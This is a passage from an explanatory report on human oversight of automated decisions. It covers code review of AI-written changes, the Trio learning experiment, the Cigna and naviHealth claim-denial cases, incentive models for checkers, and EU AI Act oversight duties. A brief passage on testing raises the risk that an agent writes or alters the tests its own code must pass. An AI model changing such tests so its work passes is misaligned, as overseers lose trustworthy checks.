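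One objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. They also cite users' accounts of failing attention and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. Neither measures how well people catch an agent's errors, so the objection remains open. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is consistent with adaptation but does not prove it.

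Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a better display will not help someone who is exhausted or lacks the skill to understand it. A third objection is that AI will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that safety rules require oversight now.

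The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the evidence on experienced workers supports, since the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether using AI reduces unaided skill. There is better evidence for the claim among people who have not yet learned the skill.

### How a beginner learns to recognise a fault

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding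 and diagnosing errors).

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). It was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. They think the group without AI got better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. However, everyone in that group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

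The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
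| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the score of the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent. The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who let the AI write everything. These results are encouraging, but the groups are tiny and the participants chose how to use the AI. Better or more motivated programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations, so telling everyone to ask for them might help less than the table suggests.

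The experiment is also a limited guide to how juniors develop. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and only four had three years or less. One critic, Tom Smykowski, notes that the experiment measured how people learn something new to them, not programming ability in general (InfoQ, 2026). Participants took the quiz straight away, so the results do not show what they would have remembered a month later or learned over a year of similar work. They also did not have to find errors in a colleague's AI-written pull request, although the debugging questions were fairly close to that task.

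Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from a chat assistant, because people using agents need to think less about what to ask. Their experiment did not test this, but it gives employers reason to doubt that a junior who completes many tasks with AI is learning to check the results.

Junior engineers also learn from colleagues. In Anthropic's survey, some senior engineers said junior staff asked them fewer questions, although one thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Code review could make up for some of the lost contact, but only if reviewers explain what they notice instead of approving code without comment.

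### What a team can change

A team could first work out how much code its people can review. Suppose ten developers can each spend five hours a week on review, and a careful review takes half an hour. The team can carefully review 100 changes a week. If AI helps it produce 200, it will have to leave half of them without a careful review or spend half as long as it should on each. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

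Smaller changes are easier to understand, but limiting the size of each change does not reduce the total amount of code. An agent can split a 600-line change into ten 60-line changes, which may make it harder to see a fault in how the parts fit together. The team would also need to limit the number of changes, for example by letting each developer have only a few awaiting review. Related changes should go to the same reviewer.

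Senior engineers may catch more faults, but requiring their approval adds work for the people with the least time. Amazon is the usual example of this approach, though whether the company adopted it is disputed. In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. A briefing note for an engineering meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

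Amazon denied this, telling Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In the AI-related incident, an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice, according to Amazon's account in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. If Amazon is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have prevented any of these incidents. No published results show whether senior approval reduced outages.

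Such a rule also depends on knowing which changes involved AI. Judging by the usage logs, 113 developers in He and colleagues' study had never adopted the AI tools, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. A team could avoid this problem by requiring senior approval for all changes to its most sensitive code, whether or not AI was involved.

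That would be one form of risk-based review. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes need no human reviewer and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Suppose a team has 310 changes and time to examine 65 closely. If 40 affect payments, passwords or customers' data, it can examine all 40 and a random 25 of the other 270. The random sample would test whether the changes the team considers safe really are. But if 4 percent of them were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain no faults about 36 percent of the time (0.96²⁵), so the team would need to combine several months' results.

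Tests written by people also help, because they run the same way on every change, however many there are. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A person can instead write a test before the agent starts, such as one that fails if a shop refunds more than the customer paid. The agent should not be able to alter that test. The person makes the judgement once and the test applies it to thousands of changes, though it catches only faults that someone anticipated. Neither He and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin studied this arrangement, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

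None of these measures will work for long unless the company also trains new reviewers. It could reserve some real tasks for juniors to do without AI, especially debugging, where the AI group in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind. On other tasks, juniors could use AI to explain concepts but write the code themselves, or the company could require them to explain AI-written code to a colleague before submitting it.

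A rule against using AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next run, after stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. They were paid online participants in a hurry, and a junior with a deadline is in a similar position. The company should allow extra time for tasks that juniors must do without AI and exclude those tasks from output targets. Before letting juniors approve other people's changes, it could also have them review several unfamiliar pull requests without AI, including some with known faults.

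## Insurance claims: reviewers with seconds per case and targets to match the algorithm

In two American insurance cases, employers gave reviewers little chance to disagree with a computer. At Cigna, doctors signed denials in seconds. At naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, staff reportedly had a target for how closely the length of patients' nursing-home stays should match an algorithm's estimate.

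Both cases involve denials on medical grounds, where an insurer refuses to pay because it considers the care unnecessary. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it for this reason. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical judgement.

### Cigna: 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

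In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe a Cigna system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. A computer flags claims that don't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses, and a doctor then signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

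Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 78 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

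The system saved money largely because it made denials cheap. Denying a claim in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated that it would turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A conventional review would probably have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors not doing one.

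Every month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica mentions no score for stopping a wrong denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after the patient has received care, so they affect only who pays. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Patients could appeal, although Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so.

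### One blood test and three reviewers

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and, in the autumn of 2021, ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The table follows his claim through the system, as ProPublica describes it.

| Stage | What the reviewer saw | What the reviewer could change | How Cigna measured the work | Result |
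|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXDX software | The diagnosis and the test | Nothing outside its list | Not applicable | Flagged for denial |
| First Cigna doctor | A batch of flagged claims, without patient records | Could formally refuse to sign | Claims cleared per month | Denied |
| Second Cigna doctor, on appeal | Van Terheyden's records | Could reverse the denial | Not reported | Denied again |
| Outside doctor | His medical record | Could overturn Cigna's decision | Not a Cigna employee | Test justified, Cigna paid |

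The first doctor had the authority to stop the denial but apparently lacked both the evidence and the time to see a reason to. The second doctor had the patient's records but still upheld the denial, because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. No patient could meet that standard on a first test. Giving checkers the file is not enough if they keep applying the rule that produced the error.

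In late June 2022, seven months after the test, the outside doctor found that it had been justified. His or her report relied partly on the test result, which van Terheyden's own doctor didn't have when ordering the test, but the bone pain was already a reason to order it. Overturning the denial also required a patient with medical training who kept appealing over $350.

### naviHealth: a target for agreeing with the algorithm

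UnitedHealth's naviHealth manages care for patients who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay. According to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, managers told staff to keep stays within 3 percent of the estimate, and later within 1 percent.

Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days, or 400 days in all. If the target applies to the whole caseload, a 3 percent margin allows 12 extra days and a 1 percent margin allows four. One patient who needs five more days than the algorithm estimated would put the manager over the tighter limit, unless another patient left earlier than estimated. If the target applies to each stay separately, a 1 percent margin allows less than five extra hours per patient.

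A case manager with a target to match the algorithm can be a poor check on it even with good information and plenty of time, because every correction that lengthens a stay counts against the person who makes it. The EU AI Act requires that overseers have the authority to overrule a system, but a target like this can penalise staff for using that authority. It also distorts the evidence about the algorithm. If staff steer stays towards the estimates, the records will make the estimates look accurate, just as the physicians who treated an invented disease produced evidence for meaningless labels.

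UnitedHealth said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage. It said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Patients have sued both Cigna and UnitedHealth. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, accuse the company in a federal court in California of failing to review claims in the "thorough, fair, and objective" way that state rules require. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. In March 2025, the court let part of the case proceed. In the UnitedHealth case, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the legal claims in February 2025 but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. Neither ruling decided whether the company's reviews were adequate.

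### Why it costs more to have a better machine checked

Even an employer that wants its checkers to find errors may struggle to motivate them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends their result.

In the model, an AI gets each case wrong with probability *p*. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0, which means accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and 1, which means catching every error. The employer can't see this effort, so it pays the checker *R* for each correct answer. In a simple version, the checker catches a share *e* of the AI's errors, which costs them *e*²/2 dollars in time and tedium.

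The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the checker misses it, so the checker expects to gain *R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2. More effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*, so the checker stops adding effort at *e* = *Rp*. An employer who wants effort *e* therefore has to pay *R* = *e*/*p*. The table shows the pay needed for the checker to catch 80 percent of the errors.

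| AI error rate | Required pay per correct answer | Cost of the effort to the checker | Average pay per case for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $0.32 | $7.20 |
| 1% | $80 | $0.32 | $79.20 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $0.32 | $799.20 |

The effort costs the checker 32 cents per case in every row. The pay has to rise because nearly all of it goes to answers that the AI would have got right anyway, so catching the rare error is worth the effort only if *R* is very large.

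This assumes that the checker cares only about money and effort, not about professional pride or patients, that the checker knows how often the AI errs, and that pay can never fall below zero. If pay could fall below zero, an employer whose AI errs 1 percent of the time could create the same incentive by paying a flat 48 cents per case and fining the checker $80 for each missed error. The fines would average only 16 cents per case, but few people would accept a job in which one missed error costs them the pay from 167 cases, and few courts would be likely to enforce such a fine.

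Yin and colleagues argue that no payment based only on correct answers avoids the problem, but their proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the rate can do much better by rewarding whole batches. At a 1 percent error rate, a bonus of about $97.50 for 100 correct answers in a row also produces an effort of 0.8 and costs about 80 cents per case instead of $80. This scheme has practical problems because a checker who works that hard still loses the bonus 18 percent of the time, and the employer has to establish that all 100 answers are right, which is the work it hired the checker to do.

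Their own remedy is to pay checkers for catching planted errors. If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of cases and pays $16 for each one the checker corrects, each unit of effort adds 80 cents (0.05 × $16) to expected pay per case. The checker therefore again chooses an effort level of 0.8, however rarely the AI itself goes wrong. The bonuses average 64 cents per case, plus the cost of preparing the errors.

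The calculation assumes that checkers can't tell planted errors from real ones and never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, but they simulated checkers who behave as the model predicts, which gives little evidence of how employees would respond. Bonuses would also tempt reviewers to warn one another about planted errors, but without a bonus the model's purely self-interested checker would have no reason to make an effort.

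### What the model advises, and where it does not apply

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, companies may respond to the paradox by delaying the use of better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary advises managers to reward oversight explicitly and to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. For example, if an AI errs in 1 percent of all cases, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10 percent. In the model, the required pay for that tenth is $8 per correct answer, and nobody needs to check the rest.

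Higher stakes also make it rational to look more closely. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out the case alone. The person does the work only if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, outweighs the effort. Suppose a claims reviewer would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, and the reviewer would pay $1 to avoid working through a file. If a right answer is worth $10 more to the reviewer than a wrong one, the extra accuracy is worth 50 cents, so the reviewer accepts the AI's answer despite being better at the task. The reviewer would work through the file only if a right answer were worth over $20 more than a wrong one.

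The economist Susan Athey has modelled how the right to decide affects effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes one situation in which the AI is useful but imperfect, and the person has the final say but little incentive to work. The best AI may then be one whose answers the person tends to dislike, because people try harder when they are unhappy with what happens if they don't pay attention. Two former Cigna doctors thought PXDX was unfair to patients, so some reviewers there may have had this reason to try harder, though it could do little for patients whose files nobody opened.

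Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox arises when an employer wants errors found but can't afford the effort needed to find them. It does not explain what happened at Cigna, because an insurer saves money on a wrong denial that nobody appeals and so may not want to pay for checking at any price. A better bonus formula would not help in that situation, and the pressure to check has to come from regulators, courts or outside reviewers.

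### What the job is like for the person doing it

Pay is only one source of motivation. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they could not finish, and several described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some then concentrated on answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse, or on students who had narrowly failed. One participant who set out to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the others. But participants also discussed choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which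 would be a poor way to find errors.

The researchers combined these accounts with an existing model of good work to suggest features for a checker's software:

- To provide variety, it can mix different types of exercise, answer lengths and mistakes.
- For feedback, it can immediately show how a correction changes the overall results.
- Autonomy can mean letting checkers sort the cases, choose which to examine first and set difficult ones aside for later.

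An insurer could adapt all three by letting reviewers handle several kinds of claim, telling them whenever an appeal reverses a denial they signed, and allowing them to put a doubtful claim on hold without missing a target. The insurer would still need to assign some cases at random, since people with complete freedom to choose their cases may avoid the hard ones.

Two of the four groups also left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it led them back to regrading everything. Leaving it out may suit a teacher checking a sample of tests, but it would be a mistake where the law requires a doctor to approve each denial, because the insurer would have no record of which claims the doctor had considered.

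The participants were all aged 20 to 32, and the researchers did not measure how many of the AI's errors the participants caught. The study gives good reasons to expect that some oversight jobs will be dull and discouraging, but no evidence that job features such as variety raise the catch rate. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim would not have caught more errors if the work had been more varied.

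### Measures that mislead when they become targets

Speed is the most obvious example. Time per case can show that nobody is reading the files, but a speed target encourages reviewers to skip the reading. A minimum time is little better, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else. The software company that set a target for merged pull requests had the same problem.

A sudden drop in agreement with the algorithm can reveal a fault, as in the heart-sounds experiment, but a target for agreement discourages reviewers from correcting the algorithm's errors.

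The override rate can also mislead. A rate far below the AI's error rate proves that reviewers are missing errors, but reviewers can match the error rate and still miss most errors. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and the company tells reviewers to overrule it in 2 percent of cases. A reviewer who overrules it on 20 claims chosen at random will meet the target but, on average, correct 0.4 errors and overrule 19.6 correct decisions.

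A low number of appeals is weak evidence that denials are correct, because many people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than argue. The share of appeals that succeed misleads in the other direction. The complaint against UnitedHealth claims that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because more than nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials, probably from people who are unusually persistent or have unusually strong cases, so the results reveal almost nothing about the other 998.

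An insurer could find out more from a blind audit, in which doctors from outside the department examine a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. If the insurer also sampled the claims it had paid, its reviewers would have no reason to approve every doubtful claim just to look careful.

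## The EU AI Act: what the law asks of the organisation that uses the system

American state rules required a doctor to review the claims that Cigna's software flagged, but did not stop doctors from signing denials in seconds. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the checker. It lists what a person must be able to do with a high-risk AI system and obliges the organisation using the system to choose people equipped for the job. However, it sets no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate.

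The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, judging creditworthiness, or pricing life and health insurance. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts.

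Having a person make the final decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

### Article 14: what the system must let a person do

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it mainly binds the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

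- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider of credit-scoring software could hide the score until the bank's employee has recorded their own view, or tell the bank to do this itself.

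The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. It requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Article 14 also does not expressly require that checkers have evidence independent of the machine. The power to override is clearer, but an employer can still penalise people for using it, for example by setting a target for matching the algorithm, as naviHealth reportedly did.

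Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches, and they judge independently, both will accept a false match 9 percent of the time. If the second person follows the first, the figure stays at 30 percent. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, as many second readers in breast screening can.

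The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The deployer's main duty, set out in the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The table compares the deployer's duties with the provider's, using the wording collected in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

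| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling the system | Make it possible to reverse outputs and stop the system | Assign people with the authority to do so |
| Understanding the system | Enable overseers to understand its limits | Follow the instructions and assign trained people |
| Faults during use | Take corrective action | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
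| Automatic records (logs) | Keep those under its control | Keep those under its control, normally for at least six months |
| People affected | No direct duty in these articles | Inform people about whom the system makes or helps make decisions |

Employers must also inform their workers and the workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Article 26 does not define "necessary" or mention time, although a regulator could reasonably argue that someone with two seconds per case lacks the necessary support. No authority can test that argument until the Article 26 duty applies.

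A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that told its office chatbot to rate loan applicants could therefore have to produce the technical documentation, have the system assessed against the Act, and register it.

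### Later dates, a weaker training duty and an unfinished standard

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

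Many systems already in use will remain exempt from these rules for longer. If the first unit of a model is lawfully on the market or in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that model only after its design changes significantly. A bank could apparently install a new copy of a scoring system in 2028 without the rules applying, if the system was first sold in 2027. Scoring models need updating, so banks and regulators will probably disagree about which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

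The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies.

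*AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Article 4 duty requires no certificate or standard course, but recommends that organisations keep records of what they do to meet it. A short general course might satisfy Article 4, but it would not be enough for someone who oversees a high-risk system, because Article 26 will require that person to have the competence and training the task needs.

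Standards are meant to turn such general wording into practical instructions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The first such standard for the AI Act covers providers' quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published in December.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). An earlier draft also covered logging and transparency, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. The new draft contains both requirements and guidance, and DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The finished standard may therefore help a software supplier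 more than a bank deciding how many files an employee can check in a day.

### SCHUFA: when following a score counts as an automated decision

A bank that relies on credit scores already has to comply with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must also have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene.

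Having a human checker does not change whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, however, a decision with genuine human involvement falls outside Article 22, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate what their checkers do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related question in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency about the data behind their score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

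The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score nearly always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender usually could not.

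The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by pointing to the person who formally signs, but it sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that nobody is checking it. If 95 percent of the refusals a scoring system recommends are right, a perfect checker will agree with 95 percent of them, and someone who approves everything will agree with them all. A regulator therefore needs to know what the checker examined as well as how often the checker agreed with the system.

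In guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities explained what they mean by meaningful human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" is not enough, nor is routinely applying the machine's result without any real influence on it. An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would not meet this standard, even with full authority to refuse. The authorities also ask organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

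### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that laws like these can do harm. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others stressed human discretion or required meaningful human involvement. He argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, whereas experiments show that people often follow bad advice, reject good advice and introduce biases of their own.

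Green also claims that such policies legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can defend an algorithm that would be unjustifiable on its own by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that official. Green wants the agency to show beforehand that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public should then have a democratic say in whether the agency may use it.

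The evidence on human checkers supports only part of the first claim. The doctors in the Strasbourg and heart-sounds experiments caught a substantial share of the errors, but far too few to make a bad system safe. The second claim is plausible but harder to establish, because Green did not measure whether agencies would have rejected these algorithms without an oversight policy.

One reply to Green is that the law could require a measured result instead of a person's presence. A deployer might have to show that its checkers catch a minimum share of planted errors without raising too many false alarms. EU airports already do something similar when they retrain screeners who find too few planted weapons.

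*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of testing whether human oversight of AI meets legal requirements. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Testing whether people catch errors is more informative, but it takes more work and the results apply only to the setting tested. A small bank might need months to collect enough test cases, and a company that plants its own errors could choose easy ones.

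Measuring how many errors checkers catch would also answer only part of Green's objection. A high catch rate would not show that an agency should use an algorithm for that decision at all. But it would provide the evidence he demands that people can do what the policy assumes, and a low rate would make it harder for the agency to defend itself by pointing to its checkers.

### The Dagstuhl framework

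Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their framework, published as a preprint in March 2026, grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices faulty output and decides whether to overrule it. In synergy, the person corrects the AI's errors but leaves its good answers alone, ideally so that the two together outperform either one alone. An organisation that needs only a reliable handover can therefore use a different test from one that claims its staff improve every decision.

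The framework adds a third layer, compliance oversight, to real-time and systemic oversight. In this layer, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The framework also includes a template for recording what the AI does, who oversees it, what they see and how they can intervene. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other.

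The template contains no pass marks, and the trials did not measure whether it helped anyone catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that how to test whether oversight meets legal requirements is still unsolved.

### How a bank could write down its arrangements

A bank that starts using a new credit-scoring system in 2028 must first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight, and the bank must notify the supervisory authority of the results.

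Under Article 26, banks that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law are treated as meeting the general duty to monitor the system, and they can keep its logs with their other regulatory records. They must still assign competent people to oversee it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough.

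In this invented example, the bank receives 6,000 loan applications a month, and the system recommends refusing 1,200 of them. The bank could write its plan as follows.

| Question | Arrangement | Evidence the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Three named credit officers, with no targets for speed or agreement | Staff rota and pay rules |
| Which cases? | All 1,200 recommended refusals and a random 100 recommended approvals | A record of who opened each file |
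| What do they see? | The applicant's documents first, then the score | Both judgements, with the times |
| What training? | Lending rules, the system's known faults and practice files without a score | Test results |
| How much time? | An average of 12 minutes per case | Actual times and any backlog |
| What power? | Each officer can reverse a recommendation, and the head of credit risk can suspend the system | Every reversal and its final outcome |
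| Does it work? | 30 planted errors a month, mixed with sound files, and a blind audit every six months | Catch rate, false alarms and audit results |

At 12 minutes each, the 1,300 cases take 260 hours a month. If each officer has 100 hours for checking, 40 hours remain for practice and tests. The evidence on whether judging first improves accuracy is mixed, but recording both judgements at least shows that the officer had a view before seeing the score.

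The bank also has to define an error without knowing whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can check whether a recommendation misapplied the bank's lending rules or relied on false information, such as a debt listed as unpaid after the applicant had paid it off.

Suppose that after six months the officers have found 144 of 180 planted errors, or 80 percent (confidence interval about 73 to 86). The bank then has an experienced lender re-examine 300 of the recommended refusals without seeing the scores or the officers' decisions. The lender finds that 15 of them, or 5 percent, were wrong. At that rate, the system wrongly recommends about 60 refusals a month. The officers reverse only 24 a month, so they catch at most 40 percent of the real errors.

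Because the audit sample is small, the system's true error rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent, so the officers' maximum catch rate on real errors could be from about 25 to 71 percent. Even 71 percent is below the likely range for planted errors, so the planted errors were probably too easy. The bank should replace them with errors like those the audit found, and check whether the officers' files contain enough information to recognise such errors.

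No authority has yet decided whether such a file would satisfy Article 26. It would be much better evidence than an organisation chart, although it might also show that the arrangement is failing. The audit's central estimate is that the bank still wrongly refuses at least 36 people a month. A credit officer can reverse a single refusal, but only the head of credit risk can suspend the system, so the plan should require that the head of credit risk receives these figures.

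## Boards: the 737 MAX and the questions directors can ask about checkers

A head of credit risk can suspend one scoring system, but a company's board approves the budgets, staff cuts and executive bonuses that affect checking throughout the company. Boards usually hear little about how well that checking works. After two new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety.

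### One faulty sensor

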